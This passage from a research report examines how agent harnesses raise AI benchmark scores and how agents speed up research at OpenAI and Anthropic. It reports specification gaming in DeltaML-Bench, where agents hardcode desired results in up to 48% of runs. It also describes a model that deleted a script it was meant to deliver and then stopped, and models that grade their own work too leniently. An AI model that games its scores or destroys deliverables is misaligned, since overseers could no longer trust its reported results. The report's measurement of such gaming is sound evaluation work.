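| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | about $50,000 | about $23,000 |

Switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter raised the score by 36 points at maximum reasoning effort and 45 points at high effort, and the higher-scoring runs also cost less. Even with reasoning effort set to none, the Provider Adapter run beat the best Standard run by 34 points.

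Astra's rise from 62.7% to 99.9% came from changing the harness, since both runs used the same model. The improvement between models is from 7.8%, the score of OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in the Standard harness, to Astra's 62.7% in the same harness. Many news reports compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, crediting the new model with a gain that came partly from the harness. The technology site TNW made this mistake in its launch coverage and corrected it in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

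An experiment OpenAI had run on Sol in July 2026 helps explain why the harness matters so much here. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and short notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also began deleting the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, Sol's score on the public set of games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output.

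OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, which Sol can normally access. The official harness removed that access, and much of the gain came from restoring it. ARC Prize keeps the interface plain so it can compare all companies' models under the same conditions. A company that already runs its models with retained reasoning and compaction cannot get this gain again.

### Machine learning and mathematics research

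*DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026) tested agents on 48 tasks that are much closer to AI research than puzzle games are. For each task, the agent gets a machine-learning paper, its code, its data and one high-end processor, and has to improve on the paper's published result. The tasks include classifying images, forecasting time series and predicting the properties of molecules. The agent often has to repair the code first.

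The team compared two harnesses. Modular, adapted from METR, is a standard harness that gives the model tools and a record of its work. ARG, which the team built, searches through a tree of possible solutions. It develops the promising branches, returns to an earlier version when a branch fails, and has the model analyse each failure before trying to fix it. Every task had 24 hours of agent time, split into either four runs of up to 6 hours or two runs of up to 12 hours. The team also checked for specification gaming, in which an agent gets a good score illegitimately, for example by writing the desired number into the code.

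| Model and runs per task | Successful runs, Modular | Successful runs, ARG | Runs flagged for gaming, Modular | Runs flagged for gaming, ARG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, four of 6 hours | 9.4% | 33.9% | 10.9% | 0% |
| GPT-5, two of 12 hours | 15.6% | 49.0% | 9.4% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, four of 6 hours | 24.5% | 30.2% | 33.3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, two of 12 hours | 22.9% | 19.8% | 47.9% | 0% |

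GPT-5's success rate was more than three times as high with ARG as with Modular. More computation does not explain the gain, because in the 6-hour runs GPT-5 processed about as many tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) with ARG as with Modular, 10.3 million against 11.2 million, and finished sooner. The team threw out results with serious violations, but that does not explain the gain either. If every flagged GPT-5 run had counted as a success, Modular would have reached about 20%, still well below ARG's 34%.

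Claude Sonnet 4 gained much less from ARG in the 6-hour runs, while using about eight times as many tokens, and did slightly worse in the 12-hour runs.

Moukpe and colleagues designed the winning harness, so it would help if another team repeated the test. They did not remove the harness's parts one at a time, so nobody can tell whether the tree search, the analysis of failures or something else made the difference. They also did not measure how often their checks missed cheating or flagged honest work. The improvements were also uneven. In six of the eight combinations of model, harness and time limit, the typical task showed no improvement, and the five best tasks accounted for between 58% and 98% of the total improvement.

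Google reports a similar jump in mathematics. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a system in which a coordinating agent splits a problem into parallel lines of work, other agents review the results, and all of them can write code or search the literature. The system solved 23 of 48 problems (48%) on FrontierMath Tier 4, a research-level test. Its underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had scored 19%. Epoch AI, the research organisation that maintains the test, entered the problems itself, so the developers never saw them.

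Examples from a separate set of 100 problems suggest where the gain comes from. On a question about tilings, the system turned the core of the problem into a logic puzzle that a standard program could solve, and wrote the code to do it. Gemini on its own attempted a purely theoretical solution, which was much harder. On another problem, the system looked up the exact wording of theorems in published papers, while models without access to the papers tried more general theorems whose conditions the problem did not meet.

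The FrontierMath comparison, however, changes more than the harness. Epoch AI normally runs models in its own harness, which limits how much text they can process. Google's system had no such limit and could work on a problem for up to 48 hours. Some of its agents could also call Gemini Deep Think, a separate system that had scored higher than a single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro on Google's own problems. So part of the 29-point difference may come from extra computation or a stronger model. Epoch AI has since corrected errors in the problem set, and its *Gemini 3.1 Pro* page now lists the base model at 27% on the new version. That score is not comparable with Google's 48%, which comes from the old version.

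### Two comparisons without a gain

METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. Critics have asked whether METR underestimates models by using its own simple harnesses instead of commercial ones. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (February 2026) tested this by running Claude Opus 4.5 in both ReAct and Claude Code, and GPT-5 in both Triframe and Codex. Triframe is a METR harness in which several copies of the model propose each action and other copies rate the proposals.

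Neither commercial harness was detectably better than the one it was compared with. METR repeatedly resampled its results to estimate the uncertainty. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what would be expected if the two were equally good. Codex beat Triframe, METR's own harness, in only 14.5% of the samples, which favors Triframe, but the difference is not statistically significant.

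The METR researcher who wrote the post looked for technical reasons why the commercial harnesses might have done badly. Some correct answers had failed because they contained stray spaces or line breaks, so the researcher rescored them. Claude Code also seemed to still be improving when it reached its limit of 8 million tokens, but raising the limit to 32 million barely changed the result.

The transcripts suggest that the harnesses were poorly matched to the test. GPT-5 ended many Codex runs by offering to do more work, although there was no user to reply. In one Claude Code run, Opus 4.5 identified its solution as poor at the last step of its plan but still submitted it. Engineers built both products mainly for people who check in on the agent's work, while METR's tasks run unattended. METR also notes that its adaptations of the two harnesses were still rough, and that a version of GPT-5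 trained for Codex might do better in that harness. METR's result does not rule out a modest gain, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that any well-engineered harness will multiply what a model can do.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in OpenAI's web app and six in Epoch AI's usual harness, for a total of eight different problems. With numbers this small, the comparison could easily miss a real difference between the two setups.

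### Why the results differ

Percentage points are a poor guide to which gain was largest, because moving from 5% to 10% is a different achievement from moving from 50% to 55%. One alternative is to compare the odds, the ratio of successes to failures. With ARG, GPT-5's odds of success in the 6-hour runs rose by a factor of 4.9. The factor was 4.0 for Google's mathematics system, 4.1 for Opus 4.7 on the harder GAIA questions (excluding crashed runs), and about 42 for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort. These are among the largest gains in their studies, and others were much smaller. Sonnet 4's odds, for example, rose by a factor of only 1.3 in the 6-hour runs and fell by about a sixth in the 12-hour runs.

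Much of this variation depends on the baseline. GPT-6 Astra gained so much partly because the Standard harness did not preserve its hidden reasoning. METR, by contrast, compared commercial harnesses with ones that already worked well. By its preliminary measurements, each model was already in the better of METR's two harnesses. A weak baseline may also help explain GPT-5's large gain on the machine-learning tasks. With Modular, GPT-5 had a success rate of 9.4%, compared with 24.5% for Claude Sonnet 4. METR describes Modular as very similar to ReAct, and its preliminary measurements found that GPT-5 did better in Triframe than in ReAct, so the simple loop may have suited GPT-5 badly. A harness designed around GPT-5 would then have had a lot of lost performance to recover.

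Gains between releases should be measured against the harness a company already uses. Its engineers probably made the easy improvements long ago, such as keeping the model's reasoning. METR's comparison of good harnesses with each other comes closest to this situation, but it covers only two models and no internal tools. None of these studies follows one company's harness from month to month while the model stays fixed.

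The gain also depends on the type of task. In DeltaML-Bench, agents can score their work as they go, which lets a search harness drop weak branches early. This would help less on a research question with no quick test. Memory matters most in tasks such as the ARC-AGI-3 games, where an agent has to use what it learned many moves earlier, and should matter less for a question that takes a few steps.

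The budget can determine which harness or setting scores higher. A harness that tries many solutions scores badly under a tight limit and well under a loose one. In DeltaML-Bench, GPT-5 with ARG succeeded in a larger share of its runs when each had 12 hours instead of 6, but it solved more of the tasks at least once when it had twice as many 6-hour runs (62.5% compared with 56.2%). Time limits also changed the result when *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gave agents and human experts the same AI research tasks. The best agents scored four times as high as the experts when each had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the best agent when each had 32 hours in total.

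Even with equal budgets, it is hard to tell which part of a harness caused a gain. *FML-bench* (2026), a study of AI research agents, points out that in earlier machine-learning tests each agent came with its own supporting software, especially its own code editor. An agent may therefore win because its search strategy is better or because it makes fewer mistakes when editing files.

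## Can AI systems improve their own harnesses, and do the gains reach harder problems?

To improve a harness by hand, an engineer reads the logs of failed runs, guesses the cause, changes the code and reruns the tests. A coding agent can do all of these steps, and in 2026 several research groups let agents run the whole cycle with the model's weights fixed.

### Searching for a better harness

Let M be a fixed model, H a harness and x a task from some collection. Running M in H on x produces a trace, which is the full record of prompts, tool calls and outputs. A scoring program gives the trace a mark r, such as 1 for a solved task and 0 for a failure. The score of the pair is the average mark:

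J(M, H) = average of r over the tasks x and over repeated runs

The search looks for the H with the highest J. Since H is a computer program, there is no formula for the direction in which to change it, so the search works by trial:

1. Score one or more starting harnesses on a set of search tasks, and save their code, traces and scores in a folder.
2. Have a coding agent, called the proposer, read the folder, work out why runs failed and write a new harness.
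3. Check that the new harness runs at all, then score it on the search tasks.
4. Save the code, traces and score, good or bad, and return to step 2.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, take the best harness and test it on tasks that played no part in the search.

Without the last step, a lucky harness can be mistaken for a better one. Suppose a search produces 40 equally good harnesses, each with a 50% chance of solving each of the 50 tasks used in the search. The highest-scoring harness will typically solve about 65% of those tasks, but only about 50% of new ones.

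In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) used Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6 to propose harnesses. A typical search tried about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds and took a few hours. The proposing model could open any file from any earlier attempt, and in the most demanding setting it read a median of 82 files per round. Most earlier methods for automatically improving prompts and code gave the proposing model only scores or short summaries of what went wrong.

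Access to the traces made a large difference. On a set of text classification problems, the median harness scored 34.6% when the proposer had only code and scores, 34.9% when it also had summaries, and 50.0% when it could read the traces. In another search, the proposer's first two harnesses each combined a structural fix with a rewritten prompt, and both did worse than the starting point. After comparing them, the proposer identified the shared prompt as the likely cause, which would have been hard to do from scores alone. It then tested the structural fixes separately and later moved to a safer change that produced the best harness of the run.

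On held-out classification problems, the chosen harness scored 48.6%, against 40.9% for the best human-designed harness. Lee and colleagues also searched for a harness that picks worked examples from a library of more than 500,000 solved mathematics problems. They tested the winning harness with five models on 200 new olympiad-level problems, and the models' average score rose from 34.1% to 38.8%. Ordinary keyword search over the same library reached 37.5%, so most of the gain came from having the library. They describe all five models as held out, although they had used one of them, GPT-OSS-20B, to choose the winning harness. The other four gained about 5.1 points on average, so the harness also helped models that were not used to choose it.

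The coding result is weaker evidence. Lee and colleagues used the same 89 tasks from TerminalBench-2, a test of long command-line jobs, both to search for a harness and to score it. With Opus 4.6, the discovered harness passed 76.4% of the tasks, compared with 74.7% for the strong hand-built harness the search started from. The difference is only one or two tasks, and the AI system proposing the harnesses had seen all 89. The researchers checked the code for strings copied from particular tasks, but a harness can overfit to a test in subtler ways that this check would miss.

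### A model that edits its own harness

*Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026) distinguishes the ability to produce useful harness updates from the ability to benefit from an updated harness. A model needs both to benefit from updating its own harness, while a strong model that proposes updates for a weak one needs only the first.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, tested this with three open-weight models (MiniMax M2.5, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and GLM-5), each of which proposed changes to the harness it was running in. The system first groups failed runs that share a cause, so that the model sees recurring weaknesses instead of isolated mistakes. The model then suggests several small edits, each aimed at one weakness. Every edit goes through a test on the tasks that produced the failures and on a second set whose traces the model never sees. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes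 in the number of passes on the two sets, the system accepts an edit only when

Δ₁ ≥ 0, Δ₂ ≥ 0 and at least one of them is above 0

The accepted edits gave the models basic advice on how to work. MiniMax M2.5 tended to explore until its budget ran out, so its new harness told it to write a first version of the required file early and change course after 50 tool messages. Qwen3.5 often repeated commands that had just failed. In one run, it could not edit a script it was supposed to deliver, so it deleted the file and stopped. Its edited harness responded to such errors with a reminder to create the missing file, and on the same task the model rebuilt the script and tested it.

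All three models scored higher on both sets of tasks in all three tests. GLM-5 had both the largest and smallest gains. It rose from 44.4% to 85.0% on AppWorld, where an agent carries out errands across simulated apps, and from 52.0% to 55.5% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repairs. On the unseen repairs, GLM-5 succeeded in one more of 66 attempts than before.

The acceptance rule rejects any edit that lowers either score, which makes nine improvements out of nine less impressive. The second set is not a clean test either, because its results are used to decide which edits to keep. Still, selection could hardly produce a 40-point rise on 180 tasks. The more important limit is that the starting harness was only a short prompt with basic file and command tools, whereas a company's working harness has probably for years included instructions for agents to save their output.

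### The same computation spent on plain retries

Each round of a harness search also gives the model more attempts at the tasks. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether repeated attempts alone would work as well as the search. The researchers gave several methods five rounds each on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the command-line test, and averaged the results over Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini.

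A model that misjudges its own work will also misjudge which part of the harness to change. When the agents had no tests to check their answers, a single attempt succeeded 68.2% of the time. Making five independent attempts and letting the model pick the one it thought best raised this to 72.3%. Using five rounds of harness search instead lowered it to 67.4%, and GPT-5.4's rate fell from 75.3% to 69.7%.

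When tests were available, agents that kept revising their solutions in an unchanged harness solved 87.1% of tasks within five attempts, compared with 79.0% for harness search. With one attempt, the best evolved harness succeeded 69.7% of the time, compared with 67.6% for the original. Even this gain came from tasks that had guided the search, and Wang and colleagues report that the evolved harnesses generalised poorly to other tasks.

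This is a serious objection to many published gains, but five rounds is a short search compared with the 20 or 40 in *Meta-Harness*. The comparison also counts the whole search against one batch of tasks. A team has to run extra attempts again on every new task but can reuse a better harness without repeating the search, so a small gain that held up on new tasks could still justify a long search.

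Harness search did much better on long games. With matched budgets, adapting the harness to each game beat repeated attempts in a well-engineered fixed harness by a relative 80% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games and 11% on the games in *EdgeBench*. Wang and colleagues suggest that games suit the method because they leave room for improvement, follow rules the model hasn't seen before and give detailed feedback along the way. Some machine-learning research has the same features, such as tuning a training run that logs its error every few minutes. But each adapted harness served a single game, which is closer to keeping good notes on one problem than to building a better general tool.

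### Reliability and reach

A new harness can raise J by helping the model succeed more often at tasks it already solved occasionally (a gain in reliability) or solve tasks it had always failed (a gain in reach). Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) call these elicitation and expansion in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, using "elicitation" more narrowly than safety evaluators do.

The two measures from the start of this account, pass@1 and pass@k, help to separate them. Suppose there are N tasks, researchers run each one n times, and task i succeeds cᵢ times. The standard estimate is

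pass@k = (1/N) Σᵢ [1 − C(n − cᵢ, k) / C(n, k)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is zero when b is larger than a. The fraction is the chance that k runs drawn at random from the n all failed. For k = 1 the expression in brackets reduces to cᵢ/n, the ordinary success rate.

Take two invented harnesses, each run ten times on the same four tasks:

| Harness | Successes on the four tasks | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@5 |
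|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 9, 0, 0 | 45% | 50% | 50% |
| B | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 30% | 53% | 92% |

For harness B at k = 5, each task contributes 1 − C(7, 5)/C(10, 5) = 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. Harness A is the better choice if only one attempt is possible. With two or more attempts, B solves more of the tasks, and A never solves more than half, however many times it retries. A leaderboard that reports only average success would rank A first.

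The formula above is right on average, provided the attempts are independent. A simpler method is to put the observed rate of 3 in 10 into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which gives 83% for B, but this method's estimates are too low on average.

Kim and colleagues applied this measure to harnesses that Meta-Harness had found with Claude Opus 5 as the proposer. Each comparison included a small open-weight model in its original harness, the same model in the optimised harness, and a stronger reference in the original harness. The reference was either a larger model from the same family or the same model with more reasoning effort. In three tests, the model answered from a fixed input: it made a diagnosis from a description of symptoms, named the criminal charges in a case (LawBench), or named the chemicals that react to form a given molecule (USPTO). These tests used GPT-OSS-20B, which has about 20 billion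 weights, as the small model and GPT-OSS-120B as the reference.

| Test | Attempts | 20B, original | 20B, optimised | 120B, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 1 | 82.1% | 84.7% | 85.1% |
| Diagnosis | 64 | 95.8% | 94.8% | 95.8% |
| LawBench | 1 | 18.9% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
| LawBench | 64 | 53.0% | 56.0% | 60.0% |
| USPTO | 1 | 6.3% | 9.6% | 16.9% |
| USPTO | 64 | 28.0% | 32.0% | 35.0% |

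On LawBench, the optimised small model leads the model six times its size by 16 points with one attempt. The lead disappears at 11 attempts, and at 64 the small model is 4 points behind. Its gain over its score with the original harness shrinks from 25 points to 3.

In its original harness, the small model solved 53 of the 100 cases at least once in 64 tries. In the optimised harness it solved 56, of which 49 were the same cases and 7 were new. Those 49 cases account for 21 of the 25 points gained in the single-attempt score, so the search mostly made the system more reliable on cases it could already solve occasionally. The net gain of three cases disappeared when the researchers prepared the harness's memory once and reused it, instead of rebuilding it for each repetition.

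Optimising the 120B model's harness produced the same pattern. Its LawBench score rose from 28% to 39% with one attempt but fell from 60% to 59% with 64 attempts.

### Where a harness does extend reach

Results were better when the agent could search for information. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from more than one encyclopedia article. One asks, in effect, who produced the film *Blow Out*. The original harness found the article on the film, then used its second search to repeat the question. In 128 runs, it never retrieved the article on the producer, George Litto. The optimised harness instead searched for the name it had just found. It reached the article in 125 of 128 runs and answered correctly in 122. The better second query let the model, with unchanged weights, answer a question that repeated attempts in the original harness had not solved.

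Overall scores on such tasks came close to those of the stronger references and sometimes exceeded them. With an optimised harness, GPT-OSS-20B solved 89.0% of the HotpotQA questions within 128 attempts, compared with 85.3% for GPT-OSS-120B with the original harness.

On the questions that HotpotQA and AppWorld label as hard, however, no selected harness in Kim and colleagues' comparisons beat its stronger reference at any number of attempts. On hard HotpotQA questions, Qwen3-8B solved 70.7% within 128 attempts in its original harness and between 70.7% and 73.2% in the optimised ones, while the larger Qwen3-32B solved 78.0%. All 40 harnesses from one search stayed below the larger model on these questions. When the researchers ran the search again with more hard questions in the mix, success at one attempt rose from 56.9% to 59.3%, almost level with the larger model, but the share solved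 within 128 attempts did not change.

The AppWorld results are more encouraging. At medium reasoning effort, GPT-OSS-120B solved 82.5% of the hard tasks within 128 attempts in its original harness and 88.9% to 92.1% in the optimised ones. At high effort in the original harness, it also solved 92.1%. The optimised harnesses therefore did not beat the high-effort result, but they let the model solve several more hard tasks at medium effort.

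Beating a larger model is hard, and a harness can bring real progress without achieving it. Comparing the same model before and after the change is more relevant to gains between releases, and by that measure the gains on hard tasks ranged from zero on HotpotQA to nearly ten points on AppWorld. The samples are also small. The HotpotQA percentages suggest there were only 41 hard questions, so the gap to the larger model would be two or three questions. All the solvers were open-weight models far weaker than those AI companies use internally. A frontier model may have fewer easy failures for a harness to fix, or it may make better use of the information a harness provides. Kim and colleagues did not test either possibility.

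The optimised classification harness also did not carry over well to new subjects. On three unfamiliar datasets, the share of problems it solved within 64 attempts was 6 to 11 points lower than with the original harness. The cause was in its code, which chose a prompt according to the number and length of the possible labels. For some label sets, the prompt allowed several answers at once. This suited LawBench, where a case can involve several charges. But the code chose the same prompt for a set of banking queries that each had exactly one correct label, so the model gave two answers and the scorer marked them wrong. Lee and colleagues had found better average transfer, to nine new datasets, with a different harness and a larger model.

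### What each kind of gain is worth in research

Reliability makes delegation possible. If an agent gets 60% of routine jobs right, a researcher who gives it 20 jobs has to check all of them to find about 8 bad results. At 95%, there is about one bad result, and she can use spot checks for jobs where a mistake does little harm. This frees most of her day, even though the agent can't do anything it couldn't do before.

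Reach can produce results that the team could not get from the model before. It is most useful when a test can pick out the one success among many attempts, as when training code has to run faster. It also matters when successes feed the next round of improvement. Kim and colleagues point out that even rare successes on previously unsolved tasks can be a basis for further search or training, whereas a harness that solves the same tasks more often adds little variety.

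The line between the two depends on the length of the task. If a project has 50 steps and any error makes it fail, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes it about once in 200 attempts, and 64 attempts give a 28% chance of at least one success. If a better harness raises the rate to 98% per step, a single attempt succeeds 36% of the time. The harness only makes the model more reliable at steps it could already do, but this makes a project that almost always failed practical. Single-answer tests such as LawBench cannot show this effect. The effect is a reason to expect harnesses to help more on long research projects than results on short questions suggest, as long as the project contains no step that the model always gets wrong.

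Greater reliability can also allow cheaper models to do the work. In *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), an automated search adapted harnesses for three small models on seven office and software tasks, such as approving budgets and writing website tests. The best of the three, Gemma 4 26B, improved its average score from 31.4% to 80.2%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89.7% in a generic harness, so Gemma reached about 89% of Gemini's score at 4% of the cost per task. Each search had a $20 budget. In the budget-approval task, the new harness gave the agent fewer tools, set out the procedure step by step and blocked it from sending the same message twice.

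Yang and colleagues found that accuracy with optimised harnesses fell from 89.1% when a task's instances were most uniform to 68.0% when they were most varied. The weakest model, Ministral 3 8B, still scored zero on two tasks after optimisation. Given these findings, a company could probably hand repetitive parts of research, such as launching standard evaluations and collecting the results, to small models in tailored harnesses. Diagnosing a new kind of training failure would probably be harder to hand over, because the work differs from case to case and needs abilities that a fixed procedure cannot supply.

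### When the next model arrives

A harness tuned to one model may not suit its successor. Yang and colleagues found that their three small models failed in different ways and needed different repairs. They concluded that a team has to repeat the search whenever it switches small models.

One way to keep the gains from a harness is to train them into the model's weights. In *Harness-Zero*, by Ye and colleagues, a small model works in a minimal harness while a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, checks each proposed action against the guidance in an optimised harness. Sol replaces poor actions before they run, and the small model then trains on the corrected record. Before training, Qwen3.5-9B averaged 23.3% over three tests, and 41.7% with the optimised harness. After training, it scored 44.3% without that harness and used far fewer tokens because it no longer had to read long instructions on every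 task.

The model learned habits from the training better than it learned facts. On spreadsheets and app errands, where the harness mostly enforced routines such as inspecting a file before editing it, the trained model did better than the original model with the harness. On the chemistry test, the trained model scored 30%, while the original model scored 38% with the harness, which also supplied facts about reactions and a program for checking molecules. Training the small model on chemistry solutions written by Sol, a stronger model, left it at its original 12%, so copying Sol was no substitute for the reviews. Because the training changes the weights, the gain counts as coming from a new model, even though a harness search produced it.

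Another approach trains the model that writes the harness together with the model that works in it. *JoMoHa* (Wu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) did this with two 9-billion-weight models, the Engineer and the Solver, and trained both on whether the Solver succeeded. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the pair reached 97.0%. Training the Solver alone gave 89.5%, and training it with an Engineer that did not learn gave 90.5%. On a shopping test and a database test, the pair beat the closest comparable method by only two or three points.

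The failure of a simpler version may be more informative. When Wu and colleagues trained the Solver and the Engineer in long alternating phases, success rose from 83.0% to 90.5% and then collapsed to 31.5%. To find out why, they tested an earlier and a later Solver with the same saved harness. The harness lowered the earlier Solver's success rate by 4 points and the later one's by 17. In one case, the later Solver had cleaned a sponge and only needed to put it on a cart, but a bug in the harness missed the completed step and kept sending the Solver back to clean it until time ran out. The earlier Solver had managed the task despite the same bug. Most of the collapse came from the Solver itself, though. Without a harness, the later Solver was still 34.5 points worse than the earlier one, possibly because it had been learning from misguided runs.

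A harness that once helped can therefore start to hurt performance even if its code hasn't changed. This supports the view that stronger models will make elaborate harnesses unnecessary, which also has some other evidence behind it. Anthropic's engineers removed context resets once a newer model no longer needed them. Yang and colleagues found that frontier models often do well in generic harnesses. In tests by Ye and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol gained nothing from an optimised harness on AppWorld.

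The same experiments also provide the best evidence that stronger models still benefit from a harness. On the chemistry test, Sol's score rose from 50% to 66% when it used a harness that researchers had developed for the 9-billion-weight model. Sol already had good working habits, but it still benefited from a program that checks molecules and from knowledge of reactions. A stronger model will need fewer reminders to save its work, but it will still need access to earlier experiments, processors to run new ones and tests that catch its errors. Ye and colleagues expect this kind of training to reduce the harness to a minimal one, not eliminate it.

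Better models should also be better at writing harnesses. Yang and colleagues tried a cheaper proposer, which allowed more rounds of search, but it produced worse harnesses because its diagnoses were poorer. If that holds for future models, a release that makes an existing harness obsolete also provides a better model for building its replacement. If the search takes a few hours, the new harness can be used for most of the time before the next release.

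## How much do better tools speed up research inside AI companies?

Most of the evidence so far comes from tests in which researchers held the model fixed and counted the tasks it solved. Anthropic pointed out in June 2026 that benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, because that depends on what happens inside the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both published figures on this in September. Their researchers' use of agents has grown very quickly, but neither company has shown how much this has sped up its research, or how much of any gain comes from better tools.

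### Agents at OpenAI

At the start of 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI made only modest use of coding agents. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computation a day and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Over 250 working days, that comes to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million. The figures use the prices that outside customers pay, so OpenAI's own costs are probably lower. They also cover everyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

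The ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays to each human workday comes from the same account. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than total human working hours. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the ratio into 24.8 hours of agent running time for every eight-hour human day, counting subagents. But running time is a poor measure of work. If a researcher starts ten subagents on the same bug and nine of them make no progress, the running time of all ten still counts. If engineers make the agents twice as fast, the ratio halves for the same amount of work.

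Experiments are closer to what a research company wants. In August, OpenAI recorded its highest number of experiments per active experimenter since it began tracking the figure in January 2025. The number rose along with Codex use, but OpenAI notes that its computing power also grew significantly. More computing power can let researchers run more experiments even without help from an agent.

OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work, using Epoch AI's list of research activities. In January, most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of the output. That share may understate the agents' influence on planning, because a decision to drop a project takes far fewer words than the code for running it.

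Researchers at OpenAI are asking each other for technical help less often, which is hard to explain by better models alone. Posts have fallen in one of the main internal support channels, and OpenAI does not believe the questions moved to another channel run by people. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting experiments saw attendance decline, and one team stopped holding them. Answering such questions takes knowledge of OpenAI's own logs and documents, so the change probably required tool access, though it may have required better models too. OpenAI could also have trained a model on its internal documents, which would count as new weights rather than a better tool.

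An AI classifier judged whether the agents succeeded at what researchers asked. Between January and July, success rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty, measured by how long a task would take a person. People still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the 4–8 hour range. Each intervention counts the same, whether it was a one-line correction or an afternoon of debugging. OpenAI also excluded sessions with an uncertain outcome, which probably removes a lot of open-ended research.

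OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to rise more slowly than these measures. It says only that the figures fit a broad impression among its staff that agents are meaningfully speeding up progress.

### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic tried to measure how much of the work AI does rather than how often people use it. Its index rates research tasks on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that AI at AL3 "collaborates", doing large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5 it would find a problem, decide what to do, build and test a solution, and deploy it with no person involved.

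In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1% in March, so nearly all of the rise happened in about five months.

To build the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company grouped them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then analyzed how people did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude grader assigned the level.

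Claude models both gathered the evidence and graded it. Anthropic's engineers had found that models rate their own work too highly and that even a separate grader is lenient at first. A constant bias would distort the level of the index more than its trend. But the trend could still be misleading if agents leave fuller records than people do, because the graders would then have more evidence of the AI's contribution as its use grew.

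The jump from under 1% to 26% also depends on the scale's thresholds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a task counts as led by AI once AI does more than 80% of the steps, and that in February AI's share ranged evenly from 40% to 80% across the company's tasks. The index would be zero. If better tools or models then raised AI's share by ten percentage points on every task, a quarter of the tasks would cross the threshold and the index would jump to 25%. Researchers would notice a useful improvement, but a much smaller one than the change in the index suggests.

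### Three causes in the same months

Both companies introduced several new models during the months they measured. These include at least:

- **Anthropic:** Claude Opus 4.6 in February; Claude Mythos Preview in April, which was not open to the general public; Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 by early June; and Claude Fable 5, which Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, covered on 9 June.
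- **OpenAI:** GPT-5.5; GPT-5.6 in July; and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's researchers were already using in July and August, before its release in September.

Agents' share of computing power grew as well. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes a July statement from OpenAI that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A share cannot exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less. The models and the harness both changed during those six months. In August, OpenAI restricted the use of Astra, and researchers moved some of the computation to other models.

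*Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary) reports that more than 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August. Running that many agents takes a model that people trust with the work, software to manage the agents and processors to run them on. If any one of the three had stayed as it was in February, the number would probably have been much lower, so it makes little sense to credit the growth to just one of them based on this figure.

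If the companies published weekly data, the timing of the gains could help identify their cause. A sudden rise on the day a new model arrived would suggest that the model caused it, while a steady climb between releases would suggest better tools or wider use. But people take weeks to learn what a new model can do, so part of that climb would be a delayed effect of the previous release.

### A test that would separate tools from models

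A company could separate the effect of new tools from the effect of a new model by testing all four combinations of old and new models with old and new tools. The table gives invented results for two imaginary companies, measured as the number of finished experiments that pass a blind review, per researcher per month.

| Setup | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, old tools | 10 | 10 |
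| Old model, new tools | 14 | 14 |
| New model, old tools | 16 | 26 |
| New model, new tools | 28 | 28 |

Both companies would report that output had risen 2.8-fold, from 10 to 28. At both, the new tools raise the old model's output by 40%, but they raise the new model's output by 75% at company A (from 16 to 28) and only about 8% at company B (from 26 to 28). This is because company A's new model can use tools that were too difficult for the old one, while company B's no longer needs most of the help. Published experiments contain examples of both. Context resets became unnecessary with a later Claude model, while the program for checking molecules still helped GPT-5.6 Sol.

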